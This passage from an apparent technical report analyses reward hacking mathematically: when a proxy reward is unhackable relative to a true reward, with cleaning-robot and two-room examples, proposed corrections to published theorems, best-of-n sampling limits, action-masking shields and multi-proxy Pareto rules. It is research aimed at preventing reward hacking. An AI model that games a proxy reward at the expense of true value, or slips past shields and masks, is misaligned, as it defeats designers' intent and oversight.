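| Clean two more rooms | (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) | no two weights have a negative sum |
| Clean three more rooms | (1, 1, 1) | the three weights do not have a negative sum |
| Give up one room for the other two | (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1), (−1, 1, 1) | no weight exceeds the sum of the other two |

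The conditions from trading one room for two imply all the others. For example, adding (1, 1, −1) to (1, −1, 1) gives twice (1, 0, 0). A proxy is therefore safe exactly when p₁ ≤ p₂ + p₃, p₂ ≤ p₁ + p₃ and p₃ ≤ p₁ + p₂. These are the triangle inequalities, so the safe proxies are those whose three weights could be the side lengths of a triangle, possibly a flat one.

Turning two of the inequalities into equations gives an edge of the cone. If p₁ = p₂ + p₃ and p₂ = p₁ + p₃, then p₃ = 0 and p₁ = p₂, which is the ray through (1, 1, 0). The other two edges run through (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and every safe proxy is a non-negative combination of the three. Scaling each non-negative proxy so that its weights add up to 1 gives a triangle of proxies. The safe ones fill the smaller triangle that joins the midpoints of its sides, which has a quarter of the area.

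The proxy (1, 0, 0), which rewards only cleaning the attic, lies outside the cone because 1 is more than 0 + 0. It fails on the gain (−1, 1, 1), where a robot switches from cleaning the attic to cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen. This switch raises true value from 1 to 2 but lowers the proxy from 1 to 0. Skalse and colleagues use this pair of policies to show that the proxy can safely leave out one room here, but not two.

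### What a proxy can leave out

Because unhackability is symmetric, the same cone is also the set of true rewards for which (1, 1, 1) is a safe proxy. This covers a second example from Skalse and colleagues, in which the designer includes every room but ignores the differences between them. If the true reward is (1, 1.5, 2), the proxy is safe because the kitchen is worth less than the attic and bedroom together, which are worth 2.5. If the true reward is (1, 1.5, 3), the proxy is unsafe because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, which is worth more. With these values for the attic and bedroom, the proxy is unsafe whenever the kitchen is worth more than 2.5.

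From these examples they draw a rule of thumb: a proxy can omit details as long as all the omitted details together matter less than any one detail it keeps. The rule does not always hold, as the following counterexample, derived for this report, shows. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 0.8 for the kitchen, and the proxy omits only the kitchen. The rule permits this proxy because 0.8 is less than either value it keeps. Yet switching from the attic and kitchen to the bedroom alone raises the proxy reward from 1 to 1.5 and lowers the true reward from 1.8 to 1.5.

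To guarantee that raising the proxy never reduces true value, the omitted rooms must be worth no more in total than the smallest gap between two different proxy values. At worst, a rise in the proxy comes with the loss of every omitted room, so the rise must be at least as large as their combined value. In the example, the smallest gap is 0.5, the difference between the attic and the bedroom, but the omitted kitchen is worth 0.8, so the condition fails.

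A less accurate proxy can be safer. For the true reward (1, 1.5, 0.8), the cruder proxy (1, 1, 0) is unhackable. It gives the attic and the bedroom equal reward, so the robot gains no proxy reward by giving up the kitchen to swap one for the other. Skalse and colleagues say that they know of no simple rule for safe omissions, and that the designer has to check that the proxy ranks no two sets of rooms in the wrong order.

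### Larger menus leave less room

The cone narrows quickly as the menu grows. Suppose the robot can clean each room with probability 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. With k = 1 these are the eight corners of the cube. For the true reward (1, 1, 1), the gain most likely to expose a proxy gives up the room that the proxy values most, takes up the room that it values least, and cleans the remaining room 1/k more often. True value rises by 1/k. The proxy does not fall exactly when

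largest weight − smallest weight ≤ middle weight / k

and this one condition is enough for safety (derived here). The next table applies it to proxies that give the attic and the bedroom weight 1 and the kitchen a smaller weight.

| k | Policies on the menu | Lowest safe weight for the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 27 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1,331 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1,030,301 | 0.99 |

One extra level of cleaning makes the proxy (1, 1, 0) unsafe, because moving from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0.5, 1) raises true value from 1 to 1.5 but lowers the proxy from 1 to 0.5.

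Once the robot can use any probability, the gains fill half of V, and the cone shrinks to the single ray through (1, 1, 1), in agreement with Theorem 1. The change from finite to infinite sets of policies is therefore gradual. If a finite set is fine enough to approximate the whole cube, the proxy must already be almost equivalent to the true reward.

### Theorem 2 and its correction

Skalse and colleagues proved that the cone, however narrow, almost always contains more than the equivalent and trivial proxies. Their Theorem 2 establishes that for any true reward R and any finite set of policies, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable with R but not equivalent to it. As printed, the theorem requires only that at least two of the policies have different visit counts.

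If R is trivial, any non-trivial proxy will do. Otherwise, the proof gradually deforms R into −R, which reverses every strict preference of R, along a path that avoids trivial rewards. Value differences change continuously along the path, so each must reach zero before it changes sign. The proxy is the first reward on the path where some strict preference of R has become a tie. No preference has changed direction yet, so this reward is unhackable with R. It has a tie that R lacks, so it is not equivalent to R, and it is not trivial because the path avoids trivial rewards.

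If policies are plotted by their visit counts, moving along the path rotates the reward's contour lines. A designer trying to reverse the order of one pair of policies may find that another pair ties first, and the rotation has to stop there.

The argument needs a path from R to −R that avoids trivial rewards. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that the trivial rewards can block every such path, as a plane can separate two points in three-dimensional space. This happens when the visit counts of all the policies lie on one straight line. Every value difference is then a multiple of the same number, so the first tie along the path makes all the policies tie. Each proxy therefore agrees with R everywhere, reverses R everywhere, or is trivial. The corrected theorem requires that the visit counts not be collinear.

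The simplest counterexample to the original wording is a set of two policies, which always lie on a line. If the second policy has a higher value than the first under R, it can have a higher, lower or equal value under a proxy, and none of these cases satisfies the theorem's claim.

The original proof goes wrong by counting linearly independent visit-count vectors (this diagnosis is derived here). Two different policies have two such vectors, so the proof concludes that the set of trivial rewards has at least two fewer dimensions than the space of all rewards. But a trivial reward only has to give the policies equal value, which need not be zero, so the proof should count independent differences between visit counts. Two policies have only one such difference. Three policies whose visit counts do not lie on a line have two, and then the path exists.

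The correction makes little difference to the theorem, since few realistic menus are collinear. A larger limitation is that the theorem does not specify how much the proxy can differ from R. On the menu with k = 100, a safe proxy exists, but its weights must agree to within about one per cent.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also finds that errors in the transition model have no similar guarantee. In its counterexample, an agent earns 1 for taking action A in one state or action B in the other, and nothing otherwise. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and a third takes A in both states. Whatever the transition probabilities, the first policy earns the maximum, the second earns nothing and the third falls strictly between them. All transition models are therefore equivalent on this set of policies, so no model can be unexploitable without being equivalent.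 The existence theorem fails here, but this poses little danger because every world model ranks the three policies correctly. The paper leaves open which tasks and finite sets of policies allow models that are unexploitable but not equivalent.

### Simplification

An unhackable proxy may create ties that R does not have and break ties that R does have. For the true reward (1, 1, 1), the proxy (1, 1, 0) does both. It gives the same value to policies that differ only in whether they clean the kitchen, and it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning only the kitchen, although the two are equal under R.

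Skalse and colleagues single out proxies that only discard distinctions. P is a *simplification* of R if it satisfies three requirements:

- When R strictly prefers one policy to another, P prefers it too or is indifferent.
- When R is indifferent between two policies, so is P.
- P is indifferent between at least one pair that R distinguishes.

The proxy (1, 1, 1) is a simplification of (1, 1.5, 2), which gives all eight policies different values. Setting a room's weight to zero can also produce a simplification. Under the true reward (1, 2, 4), the eight policies are worth 0 through 7, and the proxy (0, 2, 4) merges them into the pairs 0 and 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 7. The designer cannot create only one of these ties. If the proxy gives the same value to cleaning everything and cleaning everything except the attic, the attic's weight must be zero, so every other pair of policies that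 differ only in the attic also ties.

Simplification and unhackability are closely related. Skalse and colleagues note that two simplifications of the same reward are always unhackable with each other. The converse also holds if one allows equivalent rewards alongside simplifications (derived here). If P and R are unhackable, each is either a simplification of their sum, R + P, or equivalent to it. This is because a policy that scores strictly higher than another under one reward scores at least as high under the other, and so scores strictly higher under the sum. Two policies therefore tie under the sum only when they tie under both rewards.

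Discrete geometers study the same structure. In *Sweeps, polytopes, oriented matroids, and allowable graphs of permutations*, Padrol and Philippe (2021) sweep a flat surface across a set of points in a fixed direction and record the order in which it meets them, including ties. Each possible order corresponds to a cone of directions, and the cones fit together along their faces to fill the space of directions. For policies, the points are visit counts and the direction is a reward. Rewards that give the same ranking form one cone, and a simplification of R lies on the boundary of the cone that contains R.

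Not every reward has a non-trivial simplification, because the ties it already has may use up the available freedom. Theorem 3 of Skalse and colleagues turns this into a count of dimensions. Group the policies by true value, and collect the differences in visit counts within each group. A simplification must give all these differences the value zero. Let t be the number of linearly independent ones. The same difference may turn up in several groups, for example when an agent can pass an obstacle on either side at no cost before doing various other things, and it then counts only once. As printed, the theorem says that a non-trivial simplification exists exactly when

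t ≤ (number of linearly independent visit-count vectors) − 2

A set of two policies with different values is a counterexample to this claim. It has no ties, so t = 0, and its two visit-count vectors are independent, so the condition holds. But its only simplification makes the two policies tie, which is trivial. The example also contradicts a corollary in the paper, which states that a non-trivial simplification exists whenever a set has at least two policies and no ties.

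The problem has the same cause as in Theorem 2 and the same fix, which is to count differences (derived here). Let m be the number of linearly independent differences between the visit counts of all the policies in the set, which is the dimension of the smallest flat space containing those visit counts. If we ignore the parts of a reward that give every policy the same value, the rewards that keep all of R's ties form a space of dimension m − t.

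If R is non-trivial, this dimension is at least 1, because the space contains R. If it is exactly 1, the space contains only multiples of R. Positive multiples are equivalent to R, negative multiples reverse its ordering of the policies, and zero is trivial, so R has no non-trivial simplification. If the dimension is 2 or more, a path within the space connects R to −R without passing through zero, and the first reward on that path with a new tie is a non-trivial simplification of R. The correct condition for a non-trivial R is therefore t ≤ m − 2.

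The two versions differ in ordinary cases too. Because all visit-count vectors have the same total, the number of linearly independent ones is always m + 1. The printed condition therefore amounts to t ≤ m − 1, which every non-trivial reward satisfies. Read literally, the theorem implies that every non-trivial reward has a simplification, but according to the paper, some rewards have none.

In the cube, m is 3. The reward (1, 1, 1) has two independent tied differences, (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), so it fails the corrected condition. It should fail, because a proxy that gives any two single rooms the same reward has to weight all three rooms equally. The reward (1, 1.5, 2) has no ties and passes.

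### Two rooms and four policies

The two-room environment is small enough to work out completely. Skalse and colleagues use a reward with entries (0, 3, 2, 1), in the column order of the earlier table: 0 for staying in the left room, 3 for leaving it, 2 for leaving the right room and 1 for staying there. The four deterministic policies are worth:

- Always go left: 1.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1
- Stay put: 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1
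- Always go right: 0.5 × 3 + 1.5 × 1 = 3
- Always switch: 1 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 5

Skalse and colleagues computed that reward functions can realise only 12 of the 24 ways to rank four policies without ties. One restriction follows from the visit counts. The change in counts from staying put to always switching equals twice the change from staying put to always going right plus twice the change from staying put to always going left. If always going right and always going left both beat staying put, always switching must beat them both, so no reward function ranks staying put lowest and always switching second lowest.

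The part of a reward that lies in V is a vector in a plane, because Ω is two-dimensional here. As this vector makes a full turn, any two policies tie twice, when the vector is at right angles to the line that joins them. The six pairs of policies therefore produce 12 ties, and each tie marks the boundary between two rankings, so there are 12 rankings. *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (Cover, 1967) derives the general formula, which Cover described as the number of ways an art judge can rank paintings by taking weighted averages of their attributes. For four points in a plane, the formula also gives 12.

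Cover's formula assumes that the points are in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line. It also requires the lines joining pairs of points to have different directions (derived here). Opposite sides of a square are parallel, for example, so two pairs of corners tie at once, and the four corners have only eight rankings. The kite formed by the four policies has six different directions, so the count of 12 rankings is correct.

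For larger finite sets of policies, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives a linear programme that takes a desired ranking and finds a reward that produces it, or reports that none exists. It treats each tie as an equation and requires each strict preference to hold by at least a small margin ε. Without the margin, a reward of zero everywhere would satisfy all the constraints. Before writing the proxy, a designer can use the programme to check whether any reward produces a ranking with a particular set of ties.

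The reward (0, 3, 2, 1) is itself a simplification. Suppose the true reward is (0, 3, 1, 1), which differs only in the reward for leaving the right room. The next table varies that entry in the proxy and keeps the others fixed.

| Proxy reward for leaving the right room | Always go left | Stay put | Always go right | Always switch | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | no |
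| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| 1 (the true reward) | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | yes |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 6 | no |

The proxy is safe for every entry from 0 to 2. Between the two limits it is equivalent to the true reward, and at each limit one pair of policies ties. The proxies at the limits form the two edges of the cone of safe proxies, so the true reward has exactly two non-trivial simplifications, up to scaling and potential shaping. No other pair of policies can tie under a safe, non-trivial proxy. For example, if staying put tied with always going right, the proxy would have to rank always going left and always switching either both above staying put or both below it, but the true reward ranks one below and the other above.

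The proxy (0, 3, 2, 1) can't be simplified further. With t = 1 (for its one tie) and m = 2, the corrected form of Theorem 3 rules out a non-trivial simplification. The printed form wrongly allows one in this example from the paper, because there are three linearly independent visit-count vectors and 1 ≤ 3 − 2.

### Picking from a menu and training a policy

The finite guarantee suits a designer who has several finished policies and deploys the one with the highest proxy value. If the proxy is unhackable on that set of policies, no policy with a lower proxy value has a higher true value than the chosen one. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to obtain a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. Such validation also compares a limited number of finished policies.

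Ties for the highest proxy value remain a risk. In the cube, the proxy (1, 1, 0) gives its highest value both to cleaning everything and to cleaning everything except the kitchen. A designer who chooses between these two at random has an even chance of picking the policy that leaves the kitchen uncleaned.

A designer has more freedom in choosing a proxy reward when the set of policies is small. Cover notes that when n points in general position lie in a space of at least n − 1 dimensions, linear weightings can produce every ranking of them. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has a direction space of 300 dimensions, so ten policies will usually meet this condition. A proxy reward can then tie any policies with neighbouring ranks and keep the rest of the true ranking. But the designer has to know which policies are neighbours in the true ranking, and someone who knows the true ranking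 of ten policies can deploy the best one. The result is more useful when the designer knows the true reward but needs a signal that is simpler or easier to evaluate many times.

The set of all deterministic policies is also finite, but it is rarely small. With |S| states and |A| actions, it has |A|^|S| members, which is about a trillion for 20 states and 4 actions.

A proxy that is safe for choosing among deterministic policies may still fail during training, because most learning algorithms pass through policies that randomise. In the two-room example with true reward (0, 3, 1, 1) and the safe proxy (0, 3, 2, 1), always going right is worth 3 under both. An agent that always leaves the right room and flips a coin at each step in the left room has visit counts (0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0), so its proxy value is 3.4 and its true value is 2.6. A learner that started from always going right and stopped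 at this policy would have raised the proxy value from 3 to 3.4 but lowered the true value from 3 to 2.6, even though the proxy passes the test on all four deterministic policies.

If the learner continued until it always switched, it would end with a proxy value of 5 and a true value of 4. The starting and final policies are both in the finite set, so the guarantee covers the comparison between them, whatever policies the learner passed through. It does not cover those intermediate policies, which matter to a designer who may stop training early or who lets the agent act while it learns.

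Many algorithms make an agent explore by having it take a random action some of the time, which can change how a proxy ranks a finite set of policies. Suppose the agent in the two rooms picks an action at random on one step in five and otherwise follows one of the four deterministic policies. There are still four policies, but the random actions change their visit counts. Staying put now has proxy value 1.40 and true value 1.30, and always going left has proxy value 1.56 and true value 1.02. The two policies used to tie under the proxy, but now the proxy ranks the worse one higher.

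This fragility is typical (derived here). If R has no ties on the menu, the proxies in the interior of the cone are exactly the equivalent ones, so every other safe proxy lies on the boundary and gives at least two policies exactly equal value. A small change in the visit counts can turn that tie into a reversal, and both exploration and errors in the designer's model of the environment change the visit counts. The cleaning robot is an exception because its rooms don't affect one another. Random exploration shrinks the cube without changing the directions between its corners, so the same proxies remain safe. Where actions affect later states, the designer should compute the cone from the policies the agent will run, including any exploration.

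## Restricting a continuous range of policies

Most learners adjust action probabilities in small steps, so they choose from a continuous range of policies rather than a finite set. A designer can narrow that range, for example by banning some actions or keeping the policy close to a trusted one. By Theorem 1, narrowing the range creates no new kinds of safe proxy as long as an open set of policies remains, however small.

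### Restrictions that leave an open set

Skalse and colleagues show that Theorem 1 still applies under two restrictions that might seem likely to help. The first keeps only near-optimal policies, whose value is within some ε of the maximum, because a good learner should not end up with a poor policy. The second keeps only near-deterministic policies, which in every state give some action a probability of at least δ, where δ is less than 1. The theorem applies to both sets because each contains an open set (Corollary 2).

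To see why, we can modify a deterministic policy (an optimal one, in the near-optimal case) so that it chooses a random action with some small probability. The new policy takes every action with positive probability, and any small enough change to it gives another policy in the set, because values and probabilities change continuously. The printed proof requires the probability of choosing a random action to be greater than δ, but it has to be small. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the corollary to errors in the transition model.

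A trust region contains all policies within some distance of a reference policy. It contains an open set if the reference policy takes every action with positive probability. Designers of language models often measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is infinite for a policy that takes an action the reference policy never takes. Such a trust region therefore bans any action the reference policy never takes, which can help prevent improvements in the proxy from reducing true value.

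A budget, such as a cap on total cleaning, allows an open set of policies if some policy stays strictly under the cap while taking every action with positive probability.

For the cleaning robot with true reward (1, 1, 1) and proxy (1, 1, 0), the table gives a hackable pair under each restriction.

| Restriction | Change of policy | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy value at least 1.99 | (0.995, 0.995, 1) to (1, 1, 0) | 1.99 to 2 | 2.99 to 2 |
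| Every probability at most 0.1 or at least 0.9 | (0.9, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0) | 0.9 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| Every probability within 0.1 of ½ | (0.5, 0.5, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) | 1 to 1.1 | 1.6 to 1.5 |
| Probabilities add up to at most 1.5 | (0.5, 0, 1) to (0.6, 0, 0) | 0.5 to 0.6 | 1.5 to 0.6 |

Allowing only near-optimal policies gives almost no protection here, since the robot can stop cleaning the kitchen entirely for a proxy gain of 0.01. But the trust region keeps the loss below 0.2, because the probability of cleaning the kitchen cannot fall by more than that.

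A budget that the robot must use in full has a different effect, because it removes a dimension from the set of allowed policies. Suppose the three cleaning probabilities must add up to exactly 1.5 and the true reward is (1, 1.5, 2). Subtracting 1 from every weight lowers the value of every allowed policy by 1.5, so the proxy (0, 0.5, 1) ranks those policies correctly (derived here). Without the budget, that proxy is hackable because it gives the attic zero weight.

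### Forbidding and fixing actions

If a policy never takes action a in state s, the visit count η(s,a) is zero. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) proves that banning state-action pairs confines the visit counts to a face of Ω, which may be a corner, an edge or a flat side of higher dimension. Every face arises from such a ban. If every policy visits every state and the ban leaves each state at least one action, each banned pair lowers the dimension by one.

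Policies on a face can differ only in directions d with d(s,a) = 0 for every banned pair, so R and P need to agree only in those directions. If neither reward is trivial on the face, the proxy is safe exactly when

R = cP + (potential shaping) + (any reward on the banned pairs), with c > 0

Applying Theorem 1 here to the environment without the banned actions shows that the designer can get the rewards for banned state-action pairs completely wrong. If the ban makes some states unreachable, the rewards in those states don't matter either.

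In the cube, requiring the robot to clean the kitchen leaves the square of policies (x₁, x₂, 1). Cleaning the kitchen then adds 1 to the true value of every remaining policy, so the proxy reward (1, 1, 0) and the true reward (1, 1, 1) become equivalent. The restriction has to cover the behaviour that the proxy gets wrong. Requiring the robot to clean the attic doesn't help, because the robot could still move from policy (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0.1, 0), which raises the proxy from 1 to 1.1 and lowers true value from 2 to 1.1.

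A designer can also fix the action probabilities in a state without banning any action, for example by having the robot clean the kitchen on a random 70% of days. This works as well as a ban because it also confines the visit counts to a flat slice of lower dimension. Müller and Montúfar show that linear limits on a policy always leave a polytope of visit counts if each limit concerns a single state. Safety depends on whether the limits are equations or inequalities. Requiring the robot to clean the kitchen with probability exactly 0.99 makes the two rewards equivalent, but requiring a probability of at least 0.99 leaves an open set.

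A penalty in the reward function leaves the penalised policies available to the learner, so it does not count as a ban. Engineers usually enforce bans with a shield, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as a module that changes or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment. When the list of actions is finite, the shield can be an action mask, which removes some actions from the list. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that builds a model of a grid world automatically, computes the risk of every state-action pair, and applies the resulting mask at every training step.

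### One-parameter families

Sometimes the designer lets only one number θ vary, such as the strength of a filter or the probability of one action, so the allowed policies form a curve. If the proxy strictly increases along the whole curve, it is safe exactly when true value never decreases in the same direction.

If the proxy value both rises and falls along the curve, a policy with a higher proxy value can have a lower true value even when the two values never move in opposite directions. In the cube, with the same two rewards, suppose that as θ increases the policy moves in a straight line from (0.5, 0, 0.5) to (1, 1, 1) and then in another to (0.6, 0, 0). Both values rise on the first stretch and fall on the second, but the last policy has a higher proxy value than the first (0.6 against 0.5) and a lower true value (0.6 against 1). The designer therefore has to compare all pairs of policies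 on the curve, including pairs that are far apart.

The comparison is easiest when the policies differ in only one state. Müller and Montúfar prove that gradually changing the action probabilities in one state from one setting to another moves the visit counts along a straight segment, though not at constant speed. Along this segment, the proxy value and the true value each rise throughout, fall throughout or stay constant, so comparing them at the two end points shows whether improving the proxy can reduce the true value.

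Best-of-n sampling is a widely used one-parameter family of policies. A language model generates n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. The expected proxy score rises with n. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that, as n increases, the expected true reward either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. The proxy is safe over the whole range only if true reward rises throughout. If true reward rises and then falls, capping n at the turning point makes the proxy safe over the remaining range.

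The theorem as printed covers every bounded, non-negative true reward, but it is false for some of them. The counterexample and correction below were derived for this report. Suppose an answer has true reward 1 if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 80th percentiles or in the top 1%, and 0 otherwise. Under best-of-n, the expected true reward rises from 0.31 at n = 1 to 0.42 at n = 3, falls to about 0.18 at n = 15, and climbs to 0.63 at n = 100. For best-of-n, the theorem's conclusion holds if true reward, as a function of the proxy percentile, itself changes direction at most once. A designer who can assume this needs to check only that the expected true reward is rising at both ends of the allowed range of n.

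Khalaf and colleagues also study a softer version, which chooses among the n answers at random but favours those with higher proxy scores, more strongly as a parameter λ increases. The slope of expected true reward with respect to λ is the covariance between true reward and proxy percentile within a batch of n answers, with each answer weighted by its chance of being chosen, averaged over all batches. This formula is derived here. The printed formula takes the covariance over all returned answers, which fails for n = 1, where λ has no effect and the slope must be zero. With n fixed at 2 or more, the family is therefore safe up to a given λ exactly when the average covariance is at or above zero for every value of λ up to that point.

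In the experiments, an established reward model served as the true reward, and small proxy models learned from its preferences. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell while the proxy kept rising, and choosing n or λ well avoided the fall. Finding the turning point requires true-reward scores for a sample of answers. That is much less information than a full description of the true reward, but a designer who cannot measure true reward at all cannot use the method.

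### Infinite sets without an open subset

A set of policies can be infinite and still contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues use two examples to show that only some such sets allow a non-equivalent safe proxy. In both examples, the true reward ranks three policies in the order A, B, C, while the proxy ranks A first and ties B and C.

The cleaning robot, with the same two rewards as before, is an example. Let A be cleaning everything, (1, 1, 1), let B be cleaning the attic and kitchen, (1, 0, 1), and let C be cleaning only the attic, (1, 0, 0). Their true values are 3, 2 and 1, and their proxy values are 2, 1 and 1.

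The first example allows A and every mixture of B and C. The proxy value is 2 for A and 1 for every mixture. A also has the highest true value, so the proxy is safe and is a simplification of the true reward.

The second example allows every mixture of A and B and every mixture of A and C. The policy (1, 0.25, 1) lies between A and B, and (1, 0.5, 0.5) lies between A and C. Moving from the first to the second raises the proxy from 1.25 to 1.5 but lowers true value from 2.25 to 2. This set restricts safe proxies as much as the whole triangle between A, B and C does (derived here). Some moves within the set raise true value in directions arbitrarily close to (0, 1, −1), and others do so in directions arbitrarily close to (0, −1, 1), so a safe proxy must give the bedroom and the kitchen equal weight.

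The two sets differ in more than whether they are connected. Suppose the robot may use any mixture of C and B or any mixture of B and A. These two segments also form a connected path, but the proxy is safe again because true value rises all the way from C to A, while the proxy stays level and then rises. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete characterisation of infinite sets. A designer who wants to use an infinite set has to work out which differences between its policies are gains, as with a finite set.

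### Policies that see only part of the state

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an agent that cannot tell two states apart has to use the same action probabilities in both. Because this restriction links the action probabilities in different states, the allowed policies usually form a curved set inside Ω. Müller and Montúfar derive polynomial equations for this set and show that a policy's value is still a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities.

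This is enough to rule out simplifications (derived here). Suppose a non-trivial proxy is unhackable on the set of all such policies but ties two policies with different true values. A path within the set joins them, and some policy on the path has a true value halfway between theirs. That policy must have the same proxy value as the end policies, because a higher or lower value would create a hackable pair with one of them. The same holds for every policy close enough to it. The proxy is therefore constant on a small region and, as a ratio of polynomials, constant everywhere, contradicting the assumption that it is non-trivial. The same argument with the two rewards exchanged shows that the true reward cannot tie policies with different proxy values. Any two unhackable, non-trivial rewards must therefore rank all the allowed policies identically.

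They can still disagree about policies that the agent is unable to follow, and this gives the designer some freedom. Suppose the agent in the two-room environment cannot see which room it is in, so its policy is a single probability p of going right. Let the true reward be 3 for leaving the left room, 1 for leaving the right room, 2 for staying in the right room and 0 for staying in the left. Let the proxy be 1 for staying in the right room and 0 for everything else. The values are

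true value = 0.5 + 6p − 2p², and proxy value = 0.5p + p²

The proxy and true value both rise as p goes from 0 to 1, so the proxy is equivalent to the true reward for this agent. The proxy is hackable for an agent that can see the rooms, because changing from always switching rooms to staying put raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers true value from 4 to 2.

Making the agent blind does not make every proxy unhackable. The previous section's true reward (0, 3, 1, 1) and proxy (0, 3, 2, 1) are unhackable on the four deterministic policies, but they are hackable for the blind agent, because lowering p from 1 to 0.6 raises the proxy from 3 to 3.16 and lowers true value from 3 to 2.72.

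Montúfar and Rauh (2017), in *Geometry of Policy Improvement*, show how to find safe changes to such policies. Their method uses the value, for each state and action, of taking that action once and then following the current policy. A change in the action probabilities for an observation belongs to the *policy improvement cone* if it does not lower the average of these values in any state compatible with the observation. They prove that changes inside the cone never lower the policy's value from any starting state.

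The guarantee covers only the reward the designer uses to compute the cone. When the proxy rewards staying in the right room, the sighted agent's change from always switching rooms to staying put is in the proxy's improvement cone but halves true value. The cone also excludes many changes that increase true value. For the blind agent with true reward (0, 3, 1, 1), raising p increases true value until p reaches 11/12, but the cone includes these increases only until p reaches 1/3. Beyond 1/3, going right once is better in the left room but worse in the right one.

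If a designer showed that the proxy's cone at the current policy lies inside the true reward's cone, any step within the proxy's cone would be harmless (derived here). But the designer would have to know the true reward's action values and repeat the check after every step.

### What keeps the learner inside the class

None of these guarantees hold if the learner can produce a policy outside the allowed class. For a ban on actions, the designer has to show that the mask covers every action the agent executes, including random exploration, during training and after deployment. The mask also has to detect every state in which the ban applies. A mask in the software around a neural network works whatever the network's parameters are, whereas further training can undo an aversion that the network has learned.

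Designers often start with an outcome to prevent, such as falling into lava, and need a model of the environment to find the actions that lead to it. *RECREG* (2026) calls this model the *safety abstraction* and notes that designers often build it pessimistically from prior knowledge. Classical shields are therefore practical only in known environments or for simple safety requirements. In one grid-world demonstration in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the shielded agents learned quickly and kept out of the lava, but still committed a few safety violations.

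If the mask fails even rarely, the allowed policies again include an open set. Suppose it lets the robot skip the kitchen on up to 1% of days. Moving from (0.5, 0.5, 1) to (0.505, 0.5, 0.99) then raises the proxy by 0.005 and lowers true value by 0.005. The kitchen can lose at most 0.01 in this example, but a 1% failure rate could be harmful where a single forbidden action does lasting damage.

For best-of-n, the designer has to show that n stays below the cap and that the model, the proxy and the kind of prompts have not changed since the designer measured the turning point. Khalaf and colleagues mention methods that fine-tune a model to imitate its own best-of-n answers. If a model has learned to reproduce its best-of-10 answers exactly, taking the best of 10 new answers is equivalent to taking the best of 100 original ones, and a cap of 10 on the sampling step would not prevent this.

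A proxy that is safe for an agent with limited observation can become hackable if the agent has memory. Müller and Montúfar note that one can model an agent with finite memory as a memoryless agent in a larger environment that includes the memory and has more policies. The blind agent in the two rooms needs to remember only its last move to know where it is. If it goes right first and then alternates, its true value is about 4.17 and its proxy value is 0.5. Changing to the memoryless policy with p = 0.6 raises the proxy value to 0.66 but lowers the true value to 3.38. To rule this out, the designer would have to show that the agent carries no information from one step to the next, either internally or through marks it leaves in the environment and can later observe.

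## Requiring improvement on several proxies at once

A designer can also leave the policies unrestricted and use a stricter test for accepting a change. The designer replaces the single proxy P with several, P₁, …, Pₙ, and accepts a change of policy only if it is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it lowers none of the proxies and raises at least one. In the cleaning task, three supervisors might each score two of the rooms, and the robot would change its behaviour only if no supervisor's score fell.

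Adding up the scores would be simpler than using the Pareto rule, but a gain on one proxy could then offset a loss on another. The sum is also a single proxy, so by Theorem 1 its weights would have to be exactly right, while the Pareto rule needs no weights.

### The theorem for several proxies

Suppose that every policy is allowed and that at least one Pareto improvement exists. Then no Pareto improvement lowers R exactly when, on V, R is a non-negative combination of the proxies (derived here from Farkas's lemma):

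R = λ₁P₁ + … + λₙPₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

The easy direction of Farkas's lemma shows that this form is sufficient.

Proving necessity takes a small extra step, because Farkas's lemma needs R·d ≥ 0 for every direction d that lowers no proxy, including those that leave all the proxies unchanged. The Pareto rule does not accept changes that leave every proxy unchanged, so the guarantee does not cover them. Take any such d, and let e be a Pareto improvement. For every ε > 0, d + εe is also a Pareto improvement, and a short enough step along it from an interior policy stays inside Ω. The guarantee therefore gives R·d + εR·e ≥ 0. Letting ε shrink to zero gives R·d ≥ 0, and Farkas's lemma then supplies the weights.

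The same proof works for a stricter rule that accepts a change only if it raises all n proxies, provided some change does raise them all. Otherwise the guarantee can hold trivially. For example, if the two proxies are P and −P, any change that raises one lowers the other, so the rule accepts no changes and is safe for every true reward.

So far the theorem guarantees only that true value does not fall. Every Pareto improvement raises R only if the weights can all be chosen to be greater than zero (again assuming that a Pareto improvement exists). For example, if R = (1, 1, 0) and the proxies are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the second weight must be zero, and cleaning the kitchen more often is a Pareto improvement that does not raise R.

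Positive weights are clearly enough. To see that they are necessary, pick one proxy Pᵢ. A direction that lowers no proxy and does not raise R must leave Pᵢ level, or it would be a Pareto improvement without a true gain. Applying Farkas's lemma to the inequalities for the proxies and for −R gives

cR = Pᵢ + μ₁P₁ + … + μₙPₙ, with c and every μⱼ ≥ 0

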